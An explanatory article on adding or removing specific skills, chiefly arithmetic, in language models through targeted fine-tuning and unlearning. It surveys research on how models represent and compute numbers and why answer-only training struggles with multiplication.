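# Adding and removing specific skills in language models by targeted fine-tuning

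## What a skill is, and what it means to add or remove one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It acquires its abilities together, including grammar and arithmetic, when developers train it on an enormous amount of text, rather than from rules that someone writes into it. In targeted fine-tuning, developers train the finished model a little further on chosen material to try to change one ability while leaving everything else as it was. For example, they may want to improve the model's multiplication, or to remove expertise that would help someone build a weapon.

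Arithmetic makes a good test case because a calculator can check the answers and the supply of new questions is unlimited. A developer might want to teach multiplication and division to a model that can already add and subtract, or to remove only multiplication and division from a model that can do all four operations. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) reports an experiment on the second case, using small models and a synthetic dataset of equations and word problems.

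### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers and connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Large models have billions of weights, which contain everything the model retains from training. Given some text, the network uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

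The training loss measures how poor those probabilities were. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −log p(next token | text so far)

Suppose the text is "7 × 8 =" and the model gives "56" a probability of 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.61. If the probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. In practice, developers average the loss over many tokens.

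The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Training repeats this step many times with fresh examples. The gradient depends only on the examples in the current batch. If subtraction relies on some of the same weights and the batch contains no subtraction, the step can damage subtraction without any sign of it in the loss. This undetected damage causes much of the difficulty of changing one skill at a time.

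Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning comes later and uses a much smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the questions and the answers, and the loss is usually the same next-token loss as before. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes highly rated answers more probable and poorly rated ones less probable. The ratings can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check of correctness, which Bengio and colleagues call verifiable rewards. Multiplication suits the automatic check, but if only correct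 products are rewarded, a model that never gets a product right has nothing to learn from.

### Skills, facts, tendencies and formats

A skill, or capability, is an ability to answer an open-ended class of questions correctly, including questions that never appeared in training. Multiplication is an example. A model could store all 100 products of two single-digit numbers in a table, but there are 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers and 810 billion of two six-digit numbers. A model that reliably gets those right must have something more general than a table.

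Behind this lies a difference between training and learning, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, spell out. Training lowers the error on a finite set of examples. Learning lowers the expected error over the whole distribution that the examples came from. They also restate a score, due to Feldman, for how far a model has merely memorised one example:

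memorisation = P(correct, if trained with the example) − P(correct, if trained without it)

A model that can multiply will answer 47 × 86 correctly whether or not that product was in its training data, so the score is near zero. If the data contained the misprint 47 × 86 = 4,142 and the model reproduced it, the score would be near one, because nothing else in the data leads to that answer.

"Paris is the capital of France" is a fact. No procedure generates it, so the model must have met it somewhere. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this difference between facts and procedures in the training data. The study estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions each.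 The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. It almost never did for the mathematical questions (two-step sums, slopes, linear equations), even when it was present elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions often demonstrated a procedure, in formulas or in code, and a document that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the answers to the others. The percentages are rough because the influence scores are approximations and the documents are only a sample of the pretraining text, but these limitations are unlikely to explain the contrast.

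Arithmetic is a less tidy skill than this suggests. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a 7-billion-weight model from reciting memorised passages. They deleted parts of its weights, choosing directions in which a small change barely affects the loss averaged over many texts. Recitation fell to between 3 and 16% of its former level. The model kept 95 to 106% of its score on logical reasoning and 74 to 86% on recall of facts, but only 66 to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether a model of this size has memorised many of its sums or whether exact calculation depends on narrow, specialised parts of the weights. Arithmetic counts as a skill because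 of the questions it covers, but it may still resemble a store of facts in how easily an edit breaks it.

Politeness is a tendency rather than a skill. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes capabilities as monotonic, meaning that having more of one, such as skill at multiplication, does not reduce success. Too much of a tendency can be as harmful as too little, as when an assistant is too deferential to correct a customer's invoice. This distinction matters for removal because a model that has learned to politely decline every multiplication question has acquired a new tendency and may still be able to multiply as well as before.

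The required answer format, such as a single word, can also make a score misleadingly high or low. A marking program that looks for digits will score "fifty-six" as wrong. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists faulty answer parsing, ambiguous wording and accidental instability in the generated text among the reasons for a failed item, and therefore treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar questions. A few hundred fine-tuning examples may raise a multiplication score only because the model has learned to stop after the number. Requiring a one-word answer may lower the score because it leaves no room for a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before answering.

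### Testing a gain or a loss

After fine-tuning a model on, say, 10,000 products, the developer can first test the model on those same products. This is the weakest test, since a lookup table would pass it, but it does detect training that has failed completely.

The next test uses products that were not in the training set, along with longer numbers and word problems. A model that does well on the training products but badly on new ones has overfitted, which Triantafillou and colleagues describe as training without learning. Further training can change this result. They point to cases, known as grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but generalises only after many more steps. Models taught long multiplication from answers alone are known to struggle with this test.

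The remaining test is whether the change lasts, since developers rarely leave a model as it is. A developer who has added multiplication may later fine-tune the model on customer-service conversations. If the model can then no longer multiply, adding the skill was of little use.

The same tests apply in reverse to a model that should lose multiplication and division. Developers usually work from two sets of examples: a forget set, here multiplication and division problems, and a retain set, here addition and subtraction problems. The model should fail on the forget set and on multiplication problems that were never in it, but it can fail on the first and still solve the second. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work in which a common method, training a model to make its old answers less likely, stopped it from producing the exact target text but not paraphrases with the same content.

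Persistence is harder to achieve when removing a skill than when adding one, because someone may retrain the model on purpose to get the skill back. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) found in experiments that suppressing a model's outputs before release did not prevent later fine-tuning from restoring them. Relearning experiments measure persistence by retraining the model on the forget set and recording how quickly the skill returns.

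Adding or removing a skill is useful only if the model keeps its other skills. A model that outputs random characters would fail any test of multiplication, but it would have lost its other skills too. Lee and colleagues judge a removal method by both performance on the retained skills, which should be high, and performance on the unwanted skills after a deliberate attempt to restore them, which should be low. It is easier to forget to check other skills when adding one, because a developer who is watching the multiplication score rise has no particular reason to look at subtraction.

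### Suppression, removal and the cost of getting a skill back

Any model can learn to multiply given enough training, so the return of a lost skill proves little unless we know how much effort it took. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, counts a capability as completely removed when restoring it takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never developed it. A skill is merely suppressed when the model no longer shows it but the weights still support it, and we can detect this because the skill takes little effort to restore.

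One can write the criterion as a ratio:

cost of restoring the skill ÷ cost of teaching it to a model that never had it

If a model that has never multiplied needs 1,000 gradient steps to reach 90% accuracy and a supposedly unlearned model needs 50, the ratio is 0.05 and the skill was never removed. A ratio near one would indicate removal. Shah and colleagues don't specify a threshold or a unit for the amount of training, so each experiment has to choose its own. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) counts the tokens of fine-tuning text needed to reach a given loss. It also shows that the ratio can exceed one, since actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining increased the amount of text needed to acquire it later, compared with leaving the medical text out.

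For a fair comparison, the model in the denominator should have all the retained skills and none of the unwanted ones, because a network that can already add will probably learn multiplication sooner than one with random weights. Lee and colleagues trained such a model, their oracle model, from scratch, replacing the multiplication and division problems with more English text. The attempt to restore the skill also has to be well tuned, or almost any method will look as if it removed the skill, so they retrained at several step sizes and counted whichever recovered the most.

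Shah and colleagues think a method can be useful even if it falls short of removing a skill. If a company keeps the weights private and users reach the model only through a controlled interface, making a skill somewhat harder to restore already lowers the risk. This helps much less when the weights can be downloaded, because anyone with the hardware can take as many gradient steps as they like. Shah and colleagues also note that it is contested whether any of the methods they survey truly removes knowledge from the weights.

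### The two meanings of "unlearning"

Research on removal goes by the name of unlearning, a word with two meanings. The older one comes from privacy law. A person asks a company to delete their data, the company has already trained a model on it, and the model should become what it would have been without that data. Let D be the training set and F the part to delete. The reference is a model retrained from scratch on D without F. Since training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of examples), the comparison is between probability distributions over models. In the widely used approximate version, for every set S of possible models,

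P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical.

The newer meaning is the loss of a capability. Here the forget set only gives examples of what the model should lose, and these need not have been in the training data.

Multiplication illustrates the difference. Suppose the training data contain a million products and the forget set is 1,000 of them. A model retrained without those 1,000 would still multiply as well as before and get nearly all of them right. A procedure that meets the privacy goal should therefore leave the model more or less unchanged, which means it fails to remove the capability. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the privacy goal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the capability goal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would instead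 keep "machine unlearning" for matching the retrained model and use names such as suppression, editing or refusal for the rest. Neither proposal has settled the terminology, and most work on skills uses "unlearning" for any procedure meant to make a trained model lose a skill or a body of knowledge.

One could try to unite the two by putting every example of multiplication into the forget set. This is feasible with a synthetic data set, but in ordinary web text multiplication appears in receipts, recipes, physics homework and computer code, and it is unclear what else would have to be included. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that some general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, may not correspond to any natural subset of the data, and they exclude such abilities from their definition.

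The retrained model has another drawback as a standard, which Yoon and colleagues openly accept. Training on some data can produce what they call a derived capability, one that extends well beyond the examples. They give the case of a model trained without permission on worked mathematical solutions written by another company's model. If those solutions made it better at mathematics in general, a faithful deletion must also remove as much of that general improvement as the retrained model would lack. Now suppose that multiplication word problems also taught a model to read word problems. Retraining without them would leave it worse at addition word problems, so a faithful deletion would have to do the same. A developer who wants to remove only multiplication would call that damage. A method that spares addition may be very useful, but Yoon and colleagues would not count it as machine unlearning.

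They acknowledge that retraining a leading model to obtain the reference is usually unaffordable, but reply that researchers can name a proxy and say what it approximates. They also agree that for many products it is enough that the model does not answer, provided nobody presents this as proof that the influence of the data is gone. The privacy standard requires no further judgment once F is fixed, whereas removing a capability requires someone to decide what the capability includes. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Similarly, a model that loses multiplication but keeps addition and can write out its steps will find 6 × 7 by adding seven six times, and the developer has to decide whether that counts as multiplication.

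## How trained language models do arithmetic

How easily a developer can add multiplication to a model, or remove it, depends on how the network carries out the skill. Researchers who have looked inside trained models have found that they represent numbers in a general way that many tasks use, but that much of the calculation depends on neurons that each respond to a narrow range of problems. This arrangement lies between a separate table of products, which a developer could fill in or delete without affecting addition, and a single set of weights for both operations, where deleting one would mean losing the other.

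Most of this research concerns addition by models that have fewer than 10 billion weights and must give the answer without writing out any steps.

### From digits to tokens

Before a model processes a sum, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, and different models split numbers differently. Meta's Llama 3 models have a single token for every whole number up to 999. Alibaba's Qwen3 models split numbers into single digits. OpenAI's GPT-5 tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, although the place-value grouping is 1, 234 and 567. For numbers with more than three digits, the two groupings agree only when the number of digits is a multiple of three.

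How a number is split into tokens affects accuracy. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of equal length, up to 100 digits, and to write only the answer. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned the two numbers, they were most often off by three places.

The network then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers that training has adjusted. The list passes through the layers in turn, and each layer adds something to it:

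new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Attention copies information from the positions of earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to some pattern in the list of numbers at that position and adds a fixed pattern of its own, scaled by the strength of the response. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token. In "27 + 35 =", the information about 27 and 35 starts at different positions and has to come together at the equals sign.

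### Numbers as points on circles

Many models represent numbers with Fourier features, which are waves of different lengths. A feature with period T gives the number n two coordinates:

cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

A feature with period T places each number n on a circle, and counting upwards returns to the same point every T steps. With period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point, so the feature gives the last digit. With period 2, it distinguishes odd numbers from even ones. A feature with a period of several hundred changes slowly and indicates only roughly how large n is.

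Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied how a model uses such features. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, to add numbers up to 260, and it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then converted the list at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the highest-scoring number was often within 10 of the correct answer but seldom exact. For "Put together 15 and 93", some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and other components raised the scores of numbers with the right remainder when divided by 10. Together, the rough estimate and the remainders are enough to identify 108.

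Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needed both the long waves, which encode size, and the short waves (periods up to about 10), which encode remainders. They filtered out one kind at a time, and the table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

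The MLPs clearly do most of the estimating. Attention does more to compute remainders, but the MLPs must contribute too, because removing the short waves from both does far more harm than removing them from attention alone. The errors are also consistent with this division. The model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right when the MLPs lacked long waves, and it missed by less than 6 when attention lacked short waves.

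Pretraining supplies these features, which matters when adding a skill. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it developed no short waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54% from random weights. They then gave GPT-2-small the number embeddings of a pretrained model, kept those fixed, and randomised everything else. With the same addition training, it reached 100% in all five runs and learned much faster. The network could learn to add well when given suitable number embeddings, but the addition examples alone had not produced them.

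However, a model with periodic number embeddings may not be able to use them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, in word embeddings that predate large language models, and even in counts of how often each number appears in text. They then trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens and tested the number embeddings with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 at reading the last digit from the embeddings of a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models. It scored no better than chance on an LSTM, an older design, although the LSTM had the stronger wave of period 10. The LSTM's embeddings for numbers with the same last digit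 differed so much in other ways that the groups for the ten digits overlapped.

A wave in the embeddings is therefore weak evidence by itself. Zhou and colleagues' filtering and transplant experiments are much stronger evidence, since they changed how well the models could add. Fu and colleagues also found that models trained only on addition reliably develop circular representations when the answer spans several tokens, but not when it fits into one. This is consistent with the absence of waves in the GPT-2-XL trained from random weights, whose answers were all single tokens.

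### Addition as rotation

If a model holds numbers as points on circles, it can add them by adding angles, much as turning a clock hand by 3 hours and then by 4 turns it by 7. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three models do this for sums of numbers from 0 to 99: GPT-J (6 billion weights, 80.5% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama-3.1-8B (98.0%). They describe the representation of a number as a helix, which combines circles with a straight line:

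helix(n) = C × [n, and cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The bracket holds nine values, and C is a matrix, fitted to the model's activations, that spreads them over the thousands of entries in the list. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the "Clock" algorithm has four steps:

1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix at its own position.
2. A few attention heads (separate units within the attention layers), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position.
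3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

For 27 + 35, the angles work out as follows, with a full turn of 360° for each period.

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Sum of angles | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | even |
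| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 on division by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | last digit 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | last two digits 62 |

The circle of period 100 gives each whole number from 0 to 99 a different angle, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small inaccuracy would turn 62 into 61 or 63. Neighbouring numbers are easier to distinguish on the circle of period 10, where they are 36° apart, and on the circle of period 2, where they are on opposite sides. The numbers 62 and 162 have the same angles on all four circles, so only the straight-line part of the helix differs between them.

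The model stores coordinates rather than angles, but a standard identity gives the coordinates of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

With period 10, this is (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31, which is the cosine of 72°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs compute something equivalent, but they could not isolate the step, so rotation remains a conjecture about how the model combines the two helices.

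They have better evidence that the model uses the helix. They ran GPT-J on one sum, then on a second sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the activations for that number with a helix fitted to the activations for the first number in the original sum. This raised the score of the original sum's answer by 7.2 at the best layer. Copying the full activations raised it by 8.3, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. The helix did less well when the task was to multiply by 1.5. It raised the score by 5.2, compared with 7.9 for the full activations and 6.7 for a general-purpose compression of them with the same number of dimensions as the helix. Multiplication apparently uses some structure that the helix leaves out.

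A model could in principle represent numbers as lengths along a single line and add the lengths. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this with GPT-J's representations of numbers, which fit a line almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). For sums below 100, adding along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while the model itself was right more than 80% of the time. Small errors in position are harmless when numbers are represented on several circles that together narrow down the answer.

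GPT-J's mistakes also suggest that it represents numbers as positions on circles. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. If the correct answer is 62, for example, 52 and 72 have the same angle as 62 on every circle except the one with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a failure to carry could not explain these errors, so they attribute them to the step that turns the helix into an answer.

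### Addition as a collection of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a different conclusion. To find the neurons that matter most for each of the four basic operations, they replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to calculate correctly.

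Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For "226 − 68 =", one important neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule from a few recognisable types.

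They then switched off all the neurons of one type. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so accuracy did not collapse. Problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total, so the errors did not come from a lack of rules. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from different stages of pretraining, the rules built up gradually and already explained most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest stage tested.

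The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. A neuron that responds to even answers uses a feature of period 2, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 uses an estimate of size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's most important neurons for addition respond periodically, with the same periods as the helix. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of the mechanism. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the rules describe what single neurons do with them. Many neurons that each handle part of the range could together approximate a rotation.

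The studies mainly disagree about how orderly the computation is. A true rotation would work equally well for any pair of numbers, but Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that don't respond to some of the problems their rule covers. How orderly the computation is may also depend on the model. The helix representing the sum explains less of what happens in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method.

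*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for both views in Llama-3.1-8B. It identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that help to compute sums. The neurons fall into separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for a Fourier feature of one period. The neurons are few and specialised, as in the heuristics account, but they are organised around circles.

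The model also uses the same 28 neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 in base 10 and only later converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months. The model then tended to answer February. Copying activations from the August question into an addition problem made the model output 14 or sometimes 114, which has the same angle as 14 on every circle whose period divides 100. When the model failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", the copied activations still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases.

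This sharing complicates removing arithmetic. A developer who disabled the 28 neurons to remove addition would probably also damage the model's handling of dates, and would not notice the damage if the retain set contained only subtraction problems and general text. Removing one operation while keeping the others also looks hard. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are important for that operation alone, while the rest matter for at least one other. Deleting every neuron that matters for multiplication would therefore hurt other operations, and deleting only those unique to multiplication would leave more than half in place.

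### What breaks when weights are deleted

Merullo and colleagues deleted weights from OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to stop it from reciting memorised text. Their experiment also shows how arithmetic responds to an edit that did not target it. They chose what to delete by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction.

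Computing the curvature for every combination of billions of weights is impossible, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded, for each weight matrix, the activations going in and the gradients at the output. From these they obtained a set of input directions and a set of output directions, each with a number for how much the recorded values vary along it. Every pairing of an output direction i with an input direction j is one component of the matrix, and its curvature is roughly the product of the two numbers:

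curvature(i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

They sorted the components from highest to lowest curvature, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25.

Low curvature is a sign of memorisation because the curvature is averaged over many texts. The loss on a single memorised passage rises steeply if certain weights change, but each passage depends on different directions, so the steepness from any one passage largely disappears in the average. Directions that many texts use remain steep because their effects add up.

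The edited model kept almost all of its logical reasoning ability but lost about 30% of its score on arithmetic-heavy mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. Its score fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on a test of multi-step arithmetic, but rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on evaluating logical expressions. It kept 93 to 99% of its score on factual questions when given the source text, and its score on university-level computer science questions barely changed.

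The word problem that the edited model answered with 220 instead of 260 also came from GSM8K, and it shows how narrow the damage can be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model planned the solution correctly and worked out 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but got the final addition wrong.

Arithmetic is easy to damage, since small changes to the weights lower its score, but this does not show that it is easy to remove. Clean removal would also leave other skills intact and make arithmetic hard to restore. This edit preserved most of the mathematics score, but it removed a good part of the model's factual recall and made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed even the memorised passages, which they expect could resurface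 with further training. Arithmetic would probably recover quickly too, because the edit did not change the number embeddings, and Zhou and colleagues' network learned to add with those embeddings even though the rest of it was random.

Exact addition depends on many small contributions combining correctly, which can make the skill both hard to isolate and fragile. Disturbing a few contributions makes the answer wrong, even though most of the mechanism remains intact.

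### What wrong answers reveal

The mistakes of an intact model give further clues to its method. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems that each involved adding three 10-digit numbers. Models write a number from left to right, so they need to know what to carry into a column before they have written the columns to its right. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this carry as a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

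Φ = (sum of the next column) ÷ 10 + (sum of the column after that) ÷ 100 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, which matches the correct sum, 651.

In their "noisy quantisation" model, the network has only an imprecise estimate of Φ:

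carry used = Φ + random noise, rounded down

The best fit to the errors put the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.05. With that much noise, a potential (Φ) of 1.51 would almost never give a wrong digit, but a potential of 1.02 would fall below 1 about a third of the time, making the digit one too low. The error rate should therefore be high when Φ is near a whole number and low in between. The measured off-by-one errors followed this predicted curve fairly well (R² = 0.80).

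Probes showed that the model often had the information it needed to produce the right digit. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the sum of the current column and another to read the carry potential, and replaced the model's digit when it was inconsistent with both. This corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, accuracy reached 96.0% when they supplied the true carry and took only the column sum from the probe, but only 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum and took the carry from the probe, so the carry is evidently the weak point. These results also mean that a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the information, which is a problem for anyone who judges a skill's removal by the output alone.

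Larger models make similar mistakes. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, many errors came from carrying a 1 out of a column that added up to 9, or failing to carry from a column that added up to 10. In both cases the carry potential is close to 1. Such errors and misaligned numbers together explained 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. The carry errors looked mostly independent of each other, so a model that rarely makes a mistake on any one column can still often get a long sum wrong. If the chance of an error is p on each of n borderline columns, the chance of getting them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 74% when p is 1% and n is 30.

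Multiplication does not follow the same pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 products, from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. The noisy quantisation model, fitted to Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit products, predicted the errors worse than a flat line would (R² = −1.74). One likely reason is that long multiplication requires computing several partial products and then adding them. Carries also grow much larger. The carry potential reaches 17 in 99 × 99 but stays below 3 in a sum of three numbers.

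Bolton and colleagues also found that when Qwen3.5-2B gets the tens digit of a product wrong, the digit it writes usually has the same parity as the correct one. This was true of 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, compared with the 44.4% expected from random guessing among the nine wrong digits. For example, 47 × 86 is 4,042, so the correct tens digit is 4, and four of the nine wrong digits (0, 2, 6 and 8) are also even.

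| Model | Products correct | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Qwen3.5-2B's errors are what one would expect from a model that tracks whether a digit is odd or even separately from its exact value, which a Fourier feature of period 2 would let it do. Its wrong answers were also off by only 1.1% on average, as one would expect if it estimated magnitude separately. Bolton and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so these explanations are inferred from the outputs. The Gemma and Llama models show no such effect, possibly because they were close to guessing on larger products. A stronger effect does not mean better multiplication, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right. In the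 leftmost columns of the longest products, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one, so carrying probably matters there.

These five models are small and had to answer at once, without written steps or tools, so their scores do not indicate what current frontier models can do. Frontier models prove hard theorems, and Bolton and colleagues mention AI-generated proofs of some Erdős conjectures and a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Frontier models can also write out a long calculation or use a program to do it. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually added the numbers with a short Python script, and its few remaining errors came from not using the script or from miscopying the result.

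## Why training on answers alone fails to teach multiplication

Training a model on many multiplication problems and their answers works well for short numbers. With two four-digit numbers, a small model usually learns the digits at both ends of the answer and then stops improving. The common explanation is that an answer contains too little information about the steps that lead to it, and models do learn far more easily when the training text shows those steps. However, several models have learned long multiplication without partial products in their training data. That data had a more helpful format, included many easy problems, or was much larger.

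### How each digit depends on the others

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that 47 has a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4, and 86 has b₀ = 6 and b₁ = 8. Column 0 of the product is the units column, column 1 is the tens column, and so on. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, describe the calculation with formulas equivalent to these:

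column sum: sₖ = the sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k

running sum: ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

digit: cₖ = the remainder of ĉₖ on division by 10

carry: rₖ = ĉₖ ÷ 10, rounded down

Nothing carries into the units column, so r₋₁ = 0. For 47 × 86, the formulas give:

| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Running sum | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 | 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 | 80 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
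| Hundreds | 4 × 8 | 32 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from bottom to top gives 4042.

In a product of two four-digit numbers, the columns from right to left add the products of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 digit pairs, and the eighth digit comes from a carry alone. The middle columns have the most products to add, and each also receives a carry that depends on the pairs to its right. The thousands digit therefore depends on 10 of the 16 pairs, while the units digit depends on only one.

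The leading digit depends in principle on all 16 pairs, but a rough estimate is usually enough to find it, whereas no such shortcut exists for the thousands digit. For example, 592 × 392 is a little less than 600 × 400 = 240,000, so its leading digit is very probably 2. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) found that two Llama 2 models predicted this 2 confidently and correctly, although they most likely could not compute the whole product.

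In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a single-layer network on products of two five-digit numbers. It got the units digit right every time and the leading digit 91% of the time, but its accuracy on the six middle digits was between 9.5% and 13.4%, about what guessing would achieve. They then trained it on multipliers such as 30007, whose three middle digits were always zero, so that the two partial products overlapped in only two columns. Accuracy was 40% and 29% in those columns and at least 85% in the others. The answers were as long as before, so the difficulty came from combining partial products within a column.

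### A model that learns and one that gets stuck

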